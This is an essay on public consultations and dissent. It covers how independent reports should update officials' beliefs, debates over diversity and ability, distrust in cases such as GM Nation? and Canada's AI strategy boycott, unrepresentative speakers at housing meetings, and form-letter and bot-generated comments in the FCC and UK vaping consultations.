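Some dissenters help more directly, by telling the council something it did not know, such as that no bus reaches the new clinic on Sundays. A calculation shows how much a few such reports help.

Suppose the council's transport officer puts the probability that there is no Sunday bus at 5%. If there is no bus, a resident who has checked will say so 80% of the time. If there is one, she will still report that there is none 5% of the time, perhaps because she misread the timetable.

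Of 2,000 hypothetical towns in this position, 100 have no Sunday bus, and the resident correctly reports this in 80 of them. The bus runs in the other 1,900, but she wrongly reports it missing in 95. Since 80 of her 175 reports are correct, one report raises the probability that there is no Sunday bus from 5% to about 46%. A second resident who checks independently confirms 64 of the 80 correct reports and makes the same mistake in about five of the 95 wrong ones, so two reports raise the probability to about 93%.

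The same calculation is quicker with odds. The officer starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the bus is missing. Each independent report multiplies those odds by 16 (80% divided by 5%), so they become 16 to 19 after one report and 256 to 19 after two.

The other 970 respondents said nothing about the bus. If they never checked, they would have said nothing whether it ran or not, so their silence does not change the probability that it was missing. An official who reasons that only 3% of respondents mentioned the problem is treating those 970 people as if they had checked and found a bus. Silence from someone who had checked would be evidence that the bus ran. If one resident reported the bus missing and another, who had also checked and was equally likely to report a problem, did not, the probability that it was missing would fall from 46% to about 15%. Officials therefore need to know who was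 in a position to notice a problem, which they cannot learn from a count of mentions.

The calculation depends on the reports being independent. If the second resident copied the first one's letter, he would have written the same thing whether or not the bus ran, and the probability would stay at 46%. The same is true of 500 copies, such as letters with wording supplied by a campaign. An official who multiplied the odds by 16 for each copy would become almost certain of a claim that has only a 46% chance of being true.

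People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Suppose both residents read the same noticeboard, which may be out of date, and that if the first is wrong, the second has a 50% chance of being wrong too. The second report then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the probability rises to about 57% instead of 93%. Reports from two people who had stood at the stop on different Sundays would be stronger evidence than reports from 20 people who had read the noticeboard.

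These figures are invented, and real officials rarely know how reliable a respondent is, but they don't need to know exactly. At 46%, or even 15%, checking the bus company's website is worth two minutes, and the result will matter more than any further letters.

How often people make a point is therefore a poor guide to its value. A third independent report would raise the probability that the bus exists from 93% to over 99%, so the remaining 27 add almost no further evidence of this, though they do help to show how many people need the bus. If 400 supporters write that the new building would be modern, the council learns nothing, because it already knew that. An official or AI tool that summarises responses by listing the most frequent points is likely to leave out the two reports that should have changed the officer's mind.

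Counts are better evidence when many people have separately judged the same question. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a large majority is almost certainly right. This would favour the 620 over the 290 if they had all studied whether the move would improve patients' health. But many were probably saying what they wanted for themselves or repeating what they had heard from neighbours, and Condorcet's result does not apply to either.

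### Can diversity beat ability?

Some theorists make a much broader claim, that a group of varied people will outperform a group of the ablest. The claim comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who offered a theorem and a computer simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used it in her case for democracy.

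In the simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie around a circle, each with a random value. A problem solver is a set of three step sizes, say 2, 5 and 11. From its current position it tries each step, moves whenever the new position has a higher value, and stops when no step leads to an improvement. In a team, one member continues from where another got stuck. Hong and Page compared teams of the solvers that did best alone with teams of randomly picked solvers, and the random teams did slightly better. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

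The theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. No solver can always find the best solution alone, but for every other solution, some solver in the population can improve on it. If the population is large enough, a big random team will almost certainly include somebody who can improve on each solution where others get stuck, while the top performers will all be alike.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called the arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. She found errors in the proof and objected that the corrected theorem is trivial. The "best" team is in effect made up of copies of a single solver, which all get stuck in the same place, while the assumptions guarantee that the random team has someone who can help at every point. The random team therefore wins, but this does not show that a varied group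 of people would beat a group of experts who differ from one another.

Defenders can reply that a theorem may be easy to prove and still be worth knowing. Experts who trained together often share blind spots, and the model explains why adding another of them may help less than adding someone weaker who thinks differently. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but it doesn't show how common such situations are. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, re-ran the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. The results depend heavily on how the random values are distributed. If neighbouring solutions have similar values, as in many real problems, teams of the best solvers can do better, although a larger variety of step sizes can restore the advantage of diverse teams.

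The model also leaves out much of what makes a consultation difficult. All its solvers agree on which solutions are better, whereas the surgeon and the council disagree about whether a view matters more than a new building. The solvers also recognise an improvement as soon as a teammate finds one, but the official who filed the daughter's letter under "general opposition" did not recognise the improvement it suggested. The council has a simpler reason to consult widely that doesn't depend on the theorem, which is that it needs to hear from someone who has waited for the bus.

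### Where the argument runs out

This argument for protecting dissent rests on the information dissenters provide, and supporters can provide information too. The cleaner who supports the move and knows when the early shift ends has as good a claim to be heard as the accountant who doubts the forecast. The accountant's claim is strong as long as nobody has examined his doubts. If the council checks his figures, finds the mistake and explains it, another letter making the same point adds nothing. He may still have the right to send it, and the council may still owe him courtesy, but it no longer has reason to expect that reading the letter closely will improve its decision.

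Mill and Nemeth would object that even a mistaken critic makes other people think. That is true the first time people hear an argument, and perhaps again when new councillors take office and need to learn why their predecessors closed the clinic. The fortieth letter making the same argument is much less likely to have this effect, because readers will have learned to skim such letters.

The surgeon who opposes the new flats because they will spoil her view has told the council about her interests, and it should take account of them. Once it has done so, it learns nothing more from her opposition about whether the move is wise. The 60 people who say the council has already decided may only be guessing from its reputation. If so, they are all relying on the same source, like the residents who read one noticeboard, and the council learns little more from 60 such responses than from one.

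## Distrustful participants and those who refuse to take part

Even if the 60 people who say the council has already decided are only guessing, their distrust affects whether they believe the attendance figures, whether any reply could satisfy them, and whether they will respond next time. Arnstein thought residents learned such distrust from earlier consultations. Later writers have asked when distrust benefits a democracy, and what happens to a consultation if the most distrustful people do not take part.

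### Between trust and distrust

A person can lack trust in a council without distrusting it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described this middle position in *Trust, Distrust, and In Between* (2004). A newcomer to the town may have no opinion of the council's honesty and will read its consultation document much as she would read any other, whereas one of the 60 will read it expecting to be deceived.

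Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) explains the difference in terms of commitments. We trust people to do something if we believe they have a commitment to do it and we rely on them to keep it. We distrust them if we believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them to keep it. If the council never promised a Sunday bus, residents who expect none are not distrusting anybody. But a council that opens a consultation commits itself to listening, so the 60, who doubt that it will, do distrust it. They would have had less to distrust if the council had announced the closure without consulting anyone, though they would have had more reason to resent it.

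Active distrust can go further than refusing to rely on someone. During a dispute about genetically modified (GM) crops, a journalist predicted in New Statesman's *New Times* (2003) that people would tend to believe the opposite of whatever the government said about the crops. Anyone who does this still bases their beliefs on what ministers say, and is wrong whenever ministers tell the truth.

People can also doubt a government and depend on it at the same time. In *Social Divisions of Trust*, Taylor-Gooby analysed a 2003 British survey that measured general trust in government separately from scepticism, such as the belief that it distorts facts in its favour. Among middle-class people and graduates, the more sceptical were less trusting. Among working-class and less educated people, scepticism and trust rose together, though the link was weaker. Taylor-Gooby suggests that people with the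 confidence to challenge officials withhold their trust until someone answers their doubts, while others feel they have little choice but to trust. The survey could not test this explanation, but if it is right, a council should not assume that poorer patients who go along with its plans believe what it tells them.

### What distrust can do for a democracy

The American political theorist Mark Warren, who edited *Democracy and Trust* (1999), points out that distrust of rulers was much of the reason people built democratic institutions. Politics deals with conflicts of interest, where trusting the other side is often unwise. Elections, courts, auditors and a free press allow a resident who suspects the council to rely on others to check routine business and save her own effort for the decisions that worry her. In Rotherham, a user of the day centre took the council to court and lost, but the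 judgment put on public record how the officers' report had misled its readers. Warren's solution still requires people to trust the institutions that do the checking, so it offers little to someone who thinks the auditor and the judge are colluding with the council.

Meena Krishnamurthy argues in *(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015) that distrust, which she defines as a confident belief that others will not act as justice requires, can protect people from tyranny. Her example is Martin Luther King. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), King recalled that the city's merchants had promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, and that campaigners had suspended their demonstrations in return. A few signs came down but soon went back up, and the others stayed up. King had also lost confidence in white moderates who shared his aims but kept telling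 him to wait. In Krishnamurthy's account, this distrust moved Black Americans to take direct action, whereas people who were merely unsure of the moderates might have gone on waiting.

Her argument works best where the injustice is grave and the evidence of bad faith is strong, as in Birmingham, because a confident belief can move people just as strongly when it is false. Her definition also leaves out doubts about competence. The accountant who thinks the council cannot forecast patient numbers distrusts it in her sense only if he also thinks it is cheating someone.

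The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon uses the term "counter-democracy" for the ways citizens act on distrust between elections. His 2006 book of that name describes how they watch the people in power, block policies through strikes and protests, and put officials on trial, in court or in the press. He thinks these activities support elected government, which voters can otherwise correct only every few years, but he worries that they teach people to obstruct more than to govern. For example, a coalition that stops a clinic from closing does not have to agree on how to pay for it. In Rosanvallon's view, populism takes this to an extreme by treating everyone in power as an enemy.

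### Distrust that feeds on itself

The sociologist Diego Gambetta observed in 1988 that experience rarely corrects deep distrust, because distrustful people avoid the encounters that might prove them wrong. A resident who never goes to a council meeting will never see councillors change their minds. Officials who expect abuse can make this worse by holding fewer meetings and publishing less, which looks like proof that they have something to hide.

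Trust also seems easier to lose than to gain. In a study published in 1993, the American psychologist Paul Slovic asked students how invented news stories about a nuclear power station would affect their trust in its managers. The students said bad news would affect their trust much more than good news would. These were only imagined reactions, but they suggest that an official who has broken one promise may not make up for it by keeping another.

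OECD survey figures in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) show that 69% of people who felt they had a say in government decisions reported high or moderately high trust in their government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. The figures cannot show whether being heard creates trust or whether people who already trust the government are more willing to believe that it hears them.

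The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting people who are honest, competent and reliable, and distrusting those who are not. She thinks that both the defenders of distrust and those who want to "restore trust" are asking the wrong question. By this reasoning, a council should try to be trustworthy and give residents evidence they can check. O'Neill warns that releasing a mass of documents may not achieve this, because people must also be able to follow the information and question those who supply it.

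By this standard, the distrust of the 60 is well placed if the council has already signed a building contract, and a campaign to improve the council's image would only mislead them. If every part of the plan is still open, they are wrong and may miss a real chance to change it. But the council holds most of the evidence. Until it publishes some, residents must risk trusting either too much or too little, and those whom the council has misled before have good reason to prefer trusting too little.

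### GM Nation?

In 2003 the UK government sponsored a debate called GM Nation? on whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. People had recently learned to doubt official reassurance, because ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that the cattle disease BSE had probably spread to humans. *The origins of the debate*, from a book by the debate's official evaluators, describes government circles as preoccupied with the need to "regain" trust. The government promised to consider lay people's views alongside those of its experts (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

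The idea came from an advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission. It wanted policy to "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist" (quoted in Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*). Its chair, Malcolm Grant, also led the debate's steering board. In the Open University's *GM*, he described conventional consultation as "a sort of instruction and half-listen exercise" and said he had hoped for something different.

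The board included both a campaigner for a freeze on GM crops and the head of an industry association, but it did not control its own budget or timetable. Joss (2005) reports in *Between Policy and Politics* that the board requested £1 million, got £250,000, and received another £250,000 when Grant complained in public. The government also made the board finish before the results of its own farm trials came out, so participants could not discuss them.

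In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops to find out how people thought about GM crops. Eight were for members of the public who had not been active on the issue. Lack of trust was among the six broad concerns they raised. From the workshops the organisers drew 13 statements for a questionnaire, such as "I would be happy to eat GM food", and prepared a booklet and a film. For six weeks in June and July 2003, people discussed the subject at six large regional events, about 40 meetings hosted mainly by local councils, and more than 600 organised by churches, villages, environmental groups and others. About 20,000 people attended, and the organisers received 36,557 completed questionnaires on paper or online.

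Many respondents opposed GM crops and distrusted the people promoting them. *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), published by the anti-GM campaign GMWatch, reproduces part of the official report. Of those who returned the form, 93% thought that profit drove the technology more than the public interest did, and only 7% were confident that anyone was regulating it carefully. Among a sample of those who gave written answers, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the UK. The report included "widespread mistrust of government and multi-national companies" among its seven key messages.

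Joss heard this mistrust at a meeting of more than 150 people in Forest Row, a village in Sussex. Several compared GM crops with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which the government had cited as grounds for war that spring. They wondered whether ministers were again withholding information or distorting science to fit a decision. The chair tried to bring the discussion back to crops, but people kept returning to Iraq. A farmer said, to loud applause, that whatever they discussed was "going to be of no consequence" for the decision. The comparison was relevant to whether the audience should believe the government's promise to listen, though it may not have sounded so to the chair.

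### Were the participants unusual?

The organisers expected the open meetings to attract people with strong views, so they also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the public. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks reading about GM crops and keeping diaries, and then met again. They filled in the questionnaire at the start and at the second meeting. According to Rowe and colleagues, the organisers meant these discussions as a "control" on the open meetings.

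As they learned more, the recruits grew more worried about the risks. They remained less opposed than the people at the open meetings, and saw possible benefits in cheaper food, medicine and help for developing countries. The official report concluded that the more people engage with GM issues, the harder their attitudes become. The recruits' answers support this somewhat, but there were only 77 recruits and no comparison group of similar people who had not done the reading.

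For a larger check, the evaluators used a survey of 1,363 people representative of the British public. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, found that the open questionnaires had not fully represented public opinion, which was more ambivalent. In the same survey, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Of those surveyed, 56% thought GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with 13% of those who returned the debate's form.

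The gap between the survey and the forms was much smaller on some worries. In the survey, 85% said that too little was known about the long-term health effects, compared with 93% on the forms, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. Taylor-Gooby also cites a later survey in which 81% of people supported public consultation on science but about 70% thought the government did not listen to the results. The debate therefore exaggerated opposition to GM crops, but most of the country shared the participants' distrust. Officials who dismissed everything the participants said as unrepresentative would have dismissed this widely held view too.

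In *Consulting citizens*, Lezaun and Soneryd (2007) examine how carefully the organisers separated the "general public" from "stakeholders" who already had a position. Separating them helps to estimate what most people think, but can also make involvement in an issue look like a defect. Joss finds it patronising to invite people to debate a subject and then complain that those who came were interested in it. At the two meetings he describes, he saw students, farmers, mothers and pensioners as well as campaigners.

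### Translation quality

In *Citizen engagement processes as information systems*, Horlick-Jones, Rowe and Walls (2007) proposed a new way to judge citizen engagement exercises and applied it to the GM Nation? debate. They treat a debate as a system that carries knowledge from those who have it to those who need it. "Translation quality" is how effectively the system uses that knowledge.

The farmer's complaint at Forest Row shows what such a measure can detect. The early workshops had identified lack of trust as a concern, but none of the 13 statements on the questionnaire was about whether the government would listen to the debate. The farmer could have made his point in answer to the form's two open questions, but the organisers analysed the written answers of only 2,045 people, about 6% of those who replied, and drew up categories for the additional comments from a sample of 200. If 100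 people had made the same point, there would have been a 58% chance that none of them was in that sample.

Such complaints also reached the report through notes from the meetings and more than 1,200 letters and emails. But the key message on mistrust recorded only how widespread it was. A minister who read just that message would not learn that people had Iraq and BSE in mind, or that they expected the debate to make no difference. Addressing the first complaint requires more openness about evidence, while addressing the second requires the government to change how it uses consultations.

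In 2004 the government announced that it would allow GM crops case by case, with labelling and measures to protect other crops from contamination. Joss mentions leaked documents in which the responsible minister and her officials discussed how to "wear public opposition down". Rowe and colleagues conclude that the debate had little influence. Taylor-Gooby thinks it helped to change the government's course, and notes that the government closed the advisory commission in 2005 because nobody was about to grow GM crops commercially in the UK. Both could be partly right. Supermarkets had been removing GM ingredients since the late 1990s, and a government can permit a crop without creating a market for it. The farmer had correctly predicted what ministers would decide, but public hostility still affected which crops were grown.

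### Young's activist and her deliberator

The people at Forest Row took part even though they expected to be ignored. In *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), Young considered people who would rather protest outside. The article is an argument between a deliberative democrat, who wants citizens to settle conflicts by reasoning with one another, and an activist, who thinks that in an unequal society such discussions usually favour the powerful.

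The deliberator begins by suspecting that the activist is unreasonable and only fighting for his own side. The activist replies that he is fighting injustice, often done to other people, and that his leaflets and placards give reasons too. He doubts that powerful people will give anything up because of a good argument.

The activist and the deliberator readily agree that it is wrong for officials to hold meetings behind closed doors, and the deliberator can support a protest to open them. Even when meetings are open, the activist objects that people with money, time and connections still dominate. The deliberator tells him to come in and demand a fairer procedure, but he fears that his presence would make an unfair one look legitimate.

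Even if the procedure becomes fair, the activist objects to the choices on offer. Young's example is the American welfare reform of 1996, which left local bodies to discuss how to apply strict federal limits on support for poor families. A campaigner who thinks those limits unjust can either help to apply them a little more kindly or refuse to take part. Haringey's questionnaire on how to share out a cut in council tax relief gave people a similar choice.

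The activist's last objection would apply even if everything were open to discussion. People may have absorbed assumptions that suit the powerful, for example that poverty is mainly a lack of skills, and may sincerely agree on a policy because nobody thinks to question those assumptions. The deliberator can answer the earlier objections by improving the procedure, but no rule will reliably expose an assumption that every participant shares. This objection also applies to the activist, who may have blind spots of his own and needs to argue with people outside his movement to find them. Young sided with neither character and thought that democracy needs both, even though they will remain in tension.

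Archon Fung offered a compromise in *Deliberation before the Revolution* (2005). He thinks people committed to deliberation may pressure opponents who refuse to reason, but he says they should first assume good faith, try persuasion until it has clearly failed, and then use no more pressure than the refusal justifies. King's campaign in Birmingham fits this pattern, since its leaders negotiated before they marched. By the same standard, the 60 should ask the council for its contracts before they picket the town hall. But the council sets the deadline, and a month-long consultation leaves little time to try persuasion first.

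### Talking elsewhere

People who leave an official discussion often start another. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), called the places where subordinated groups do this "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example is the American feminist movement, which had its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Women developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" there and then brought them to the wider public. Carmita Wood did not have the term "sexual harassment" when she left Cornell. It came out of conversations with other women, and a better questionnaire would not have supplied it.

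Fraser admits that some counterpublics are undemocratic, and people who talk only to allies may become more extreme, as Sunstein's groups in Colorado did. But she expects counterpublics to take their arguments back to the wider public. Deliberative democrats can therefore accept them as one part of a larger discussion. A council could, for example, ask a carers' group to meet without officials and then read what the group writes.

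Chantal Mouffe's theory of "agonism", set out in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), starts from the view that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every settlement excludes somebody. She is less interested in bringing everyone into one discussion than in turning enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. On this view, the 60 are taking part in an ordinary political struggle, and the council should not treat their hostility as a communication problem.

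Deliberative theorists reply that Mouffe says little about how adversaries should reach a decision. They add that the adversaries she describes must already agree on liberty and equality, and Knops has argued that they could reach such an agreement only through something like deliberation. Agonism also supports boycotts less than it first appears to, because Mouffe has criticised radicals who walk away from political institutions and wants them to enter those institutions and fight for control.

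### The Grand débat and its rival

In November 2018 a planned rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests in France, which soon turned against the political system as a whole. President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national consultation, the Grand débat, from January to March 2019. The head of the independent commission on public debates was to run it but withdrew after a row about her salary. Two ministers took over, with five guarantors to monitor fairness. The government set four themes: taxes and spending, public services, the environment, and democracy. People held about 10,000 local meetings and posted nearly two million contributions online.

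Many yellow vests thought the result was fixed. Some of them opened a rival website, the Vrai débat ("real debate"), where about 45,000 people took part. Unlike the official site, it let users comment and vote on one another's proposals, and they cast around a million votes. Their favourites included the return of a wealth tax that Macron had largely abolished and a referendum that citizens could call themselves. The official questionnaire asked instead about making it easier to use an existing type of referendum, which members of parliament have to start.

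In April Macron announced income tax cuts and a citizens' convention on climate, but rejected both demands. Many people had also raised them in the official debate, so the ideas reached him despite the boycott. But the official responses could not show how strongly people who had stayed away supported them. The rival votes could not measure support across the whole country either, because their voters were also self-selected.

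### The boycott in Canada

Canada's government allowed 31 days in October 2025 for the consultation on its AI strategy. Scassa points out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. ISED, the department in charge, reports in *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* that there were more than 11,000 participants, 35% of them from the IT and technology sector. Critics announced a boycott in an open letter that called the survey biased and requested a later deadline and human rights experts on the government's AI task force. Black scholars separately protested that the task force had no Black members, and the government later added a law student.

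The boycotters' alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, ran from January to 23 March 2026. Its organisers wrote guides for people with different levels of knowledge and encouraged communities to hold their own discussions. Telecommunities Canada's *Submission to People's Consultation on AI* (2026), for example, combined members' online answers with a discussion on Zoom.

The organisers sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and other ministers on 30 March. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) gives examples. Several people feared losing jobs and income. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human rights assessments of public sector AI, and openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. Another group suggested taxing companies that profit from AI. A parents' group in Vancouver objected that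 public discussion treats AI as inevitable. The objection is similar to the last complaint of Young's activist, and it would be hard to accommodate in a consultation on how to adopt AI.

Some of these concerns had already reached the government. OpenMedia's *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission* shows that one campaign group shared the boycotters' complaints but still responded to the official consultation. Scassa also found calls for strict regulation throughout the official summary. The rival consultation added more specific demands and a record of who had refused to take part in the official one, but its 65 submissions are too few to show how many Canadians agreed with those demands.

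The covering letter, which Marita (2026) forwarded to fellow contributors, gives protest and "lack of capacity" as the reasons these views were missing from the official consultation. A later deadline and some money might have helped an overworked charity take part, but people who thought the survey was biased wanted a different survey. According to the letter, the organisers had also submitted their original protest to the official consultation. The government therefore had the boycotters' reasons in writing, yet Scassa found no mention of the controversy in its summary.

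### What a faithful summary cannot contain

Mahajan's audit compared that summary with the responses the government received. Even a summary that scored perfectly on such a test would leave out everyone who did not respond, which can greatly understate how common a view is. Suppose people who think the clinic's closure is already settled are one-fifth as likely to respond as everybody else. The 60 who responded make up 6% of the 1,000 responses, and an accurate summary will report 6%. If people with this view had responded at the same rate as their neighbours, they would have sent 300 of 1,240 responses, or 24%.

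The figure of one-fifth is invented, and the council could not work out the real figure from the responses it received. Nor could it be sure that distrust had kept people away. Taylor-Gooby reports that middle-class people, who seemed less sceptical in this field, were much more willing to take part in consultations, which suggests that distrustful people are often missing. But GM Nation? attracted large numbers of people who were suspicious, probably because they cared about the subject and had campaign groups and churches to organise meetings. To find out which happened in its own town, a council would have to ask some of the people who never replied.

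## Privileged objectors, organised campaigns and fake responses

Distrust may keep some critics away from a consultation, but many who do take part need little help to be heard. Opponents can also make themselves look more numerous by organising real supporters or inventing fake ones. Both points weaken the case for giving critics special protection. Some of the best evidence about privileged objectors comes from housing meetings around Boston.

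### Who speaks at a housing meeting

In Massachusetts, developers who want to build something that local rules don't automatically allow must go before a planning or zoning board, where neighbours can speak. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick collected the minutes of these meetings from 97 cities and towns for 2015 to 2017. They coded every comment on a proposal for more than one home as supportive, opposed or neutral. Most of the minutes gave speakers' names and addresses, so they found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers in the voter register.

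| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Years registered at their address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Share of elections they voted in | 50% | 27% |

The register doesn't show who owns a home, so for one town, Arlington, the researchers looked up all 85 speakers in the property records. Renters made up 39% of the town's residents but 22% of its speakers.

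Of the comments, 63% opposed the new housing and 14.6% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these towns voted to keep a state law that lets some developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. In Cambridge, 80% voted to keep it, but only 40% of comments at meetings there favoured new homes. The gap is large, though the comparison is imperfect because someone can consistently support such a law and still think a particular building is badly designed.

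Older speakers were no more likely to object than younger ones, so age does not explain the opposition. Einstein and colleagues point instead to who gains and who loses. A new building brings noise, traffic and perhaps lower house prices to a few neighbours, while its benefits are spread across many people, including some in other towns who have not yet thought of moving. A meeting with a representative mix of ages and sexes might therefore still consist mostly of opponents.

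Making meetings easier to attend has not helped much either. *Still Muted*, a study of meetings that moved online during the pandemic, found that speakers were about as unrepresentative as before and just as opposed to new housing. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities. Speakers there were also older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than registered voters. When cities stopped letting people speak remotely, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. These meetings covered all council business, so the study supports the finding about who speaks but not the one about opposition to housing.

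Boards sometimes give these speakers much of what they want. In Cambridge, a developer proposed to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes, and neighbours objected to the density, the parking and the risk to their foundations. The board asked for more studies. Three months later the developer returned with the studies and a new plan for only three homes, with twice as much parking per home. In Worcester, a much poorer city, a developer cut a plan for 36 flats to 24, then withdrew it when the neighbours still objected. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but 60% of the 115 American mayors the researchers surveyed thought that a small group with strong views influenced housing development more than majority opinion did.

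### Two verdicts on the same homeowner

Suppose a retired engineer owns a house beside a proposed block of flats, votes in every election, and tells the board that the building will flood her basement.

Arnstein's argument gives her no special protection, just as it gives none to the surgeon who opposes the clinic's move, and strengthening her position would hurt the tenants who need the flats. Arnstein's ladder obscures this because its rungs are the same whoever the residents are. The neighbours in Cambridge bargained over a plan and changed it, much as the residents of Philadelphia did, but only the Philadelphia residents had little power to begin with.

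The argument from legitimacy entitles the engineer to an answer, as it did the surgeon, but it also covers people who might rent the flats. The decision affects them even if they live in another town and have never heard of the meeting, so a board that satisfies everyone in the room may still owe them a justification.

The verdicts are compatible if the engineer gets an answer but no extra power. The board should find out whether her basement would flood and, if so, have the developer fix the drainage. It should not remove flats from the plan merely because she and her friends have attended three meetings in a row. In Cambridge, the study of the foundations was a response to a reason. Dropping the fourth home looks more like a concession to pressure, since the developer said it was because a number of neighbours thought four was too many.

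Privileged objectors may also be right. Almost 15% of opposing comments mentioned flooding, often with details about particular basements and streets that a developer's consultant could easily miss. Einstein and colleagues hesitate to conclude that boards should discount the people most affected, because American cities had earlier let developers dominate planning at the neighbours' expense. They do point out that notifying tenants would be an easy improvement. Many towns send meeting notices to the owners of neighbouring buildings, so tenants may not hear about the plan.

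### Letters by the thousand

In a form-letter campaign, an organisation writes a response, and its supporters add their names and send it. Such campaigns can produce almost all the responses to a consultation. When the UK government consulted on plain packaging for tobacco, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to a study described in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

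American agencies commonly group identical letters, publish one copy with a count, and answer its points once. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, endorsed publishing a single representative copy. The practice suits the legal duty to answer significant comments, because a comment's significance depends on what it says. But grouping can hide new information when people personalise the letter. For example, a dialysis patient might add a line about her own journey to the hospital to a charity's letter, and the agency may miss it if software files her letter with 20,000 others.

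People who send a form letter may fully agree with it. A carer with ten free minutes might sign her union's letter because she would have written the same thing if she had more time. Writing a submission takes time and skill, so campaigns reduce one of the inequalities in consultation. But a company with a marketing budget can organise a campaign just as easily, and officials often cannot tell from the letters how much the signatories knew or cared.

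It can be hard to tell whether the people commenting in a consultation exist. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal the "net neutrality" rules, which made internet providers treat all traffic equally. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) reports that 17 million of these comments supported repeal. After researchers removed the likely fakes, only 800,000 comments remained, and the vast majority of those supported the rules. About five million of the original comments had not supported repeal, so the researchers must have discarded at least four million of those as well.

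*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019) cites an analysis that traced more than 21 million of the comments to search-and-replace techniques, in which a program swaps words and phrases so that copies look different. Some of these may have come from real people, because an honest campaign that lets supporters build a letter from ready-made sentences could leave similar traces. Weiss then used a language model to write comments that readers could not distinguish from comments by people. Each was unique, so looking for copies will not catch fakes of this kind.

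### The vaping consultation

On 12 October 2023 the UK government opened an eight-week consultation on phasing out tobacco sales and reducing vaping among children. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care judged 90,835 of them, or 76%, to be from bots (automated programs) and analysed the other 27,921. Among valid respondents who answered the question, 79.6% wanted restrictions on disposable vapes and 18% did not. A smaller majority, 69%, wanted to ban them.

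Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later used a freedom of information request to find out what the department had discarded. They published their study in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), it was the first peer-reviewed study to show bots interfering on this scale in a government consultation on health policy.

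Bot Mutiny reports from the study that none of the discarded responses contained written comments. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. They also said the respondent had heard of the consultation through social media. Maani and Gilmore calculated that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions if the department had counted every response.

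The department gave two grounds for its judgement. First, the data did not fit the path that a person filling in the form by hand would follow. For example, if a form does not show the second page until the respondent has answered the first, a record with answers only on the second page must have reached the server some other way. Second, many responses were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

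Nobody outside the department has been able to check this. It has not disclosed its exact tests. It refused the researchers' first request on grounds of cost, and a narrower one because it considered the technical and demographic data exempt from disclosure. It finally released only the content of the responses. A campaign website could have collected real supporters' answers and forwarded them from its own server, which would be an innocent explanation for much of the pattern. No evidence has emerged that this happened, and the department presumably ruled it out, since it called the responses "unambiguously" automated, but outsiders cannot verify that conclusion.

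Maani and Gilmore think the scale and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign resembling the tobacco industry's past efforts, but they say the data cannot establish who was responsible. Opponents of vaping may have used the same method. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* cites a watchdog group's report that a single bot sent the US Food and Drug Administration at least 255,000 comments against vaping.

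### When a filter removes real people

Testing whether a response could have come through the form doesn't involve judging the respondent's opinions or education. Other common tests are riskier. *Equitable spam detection and prevention in a community-engaged public health survey* lists several, including duplicate IP addresses, unusually fast completion, and "honeypot" questions that only a program can see. Several carers may share an IP address because they use the same library computer, and someone who only wants to say that the council has already made its decision can finish in 40 seconds.

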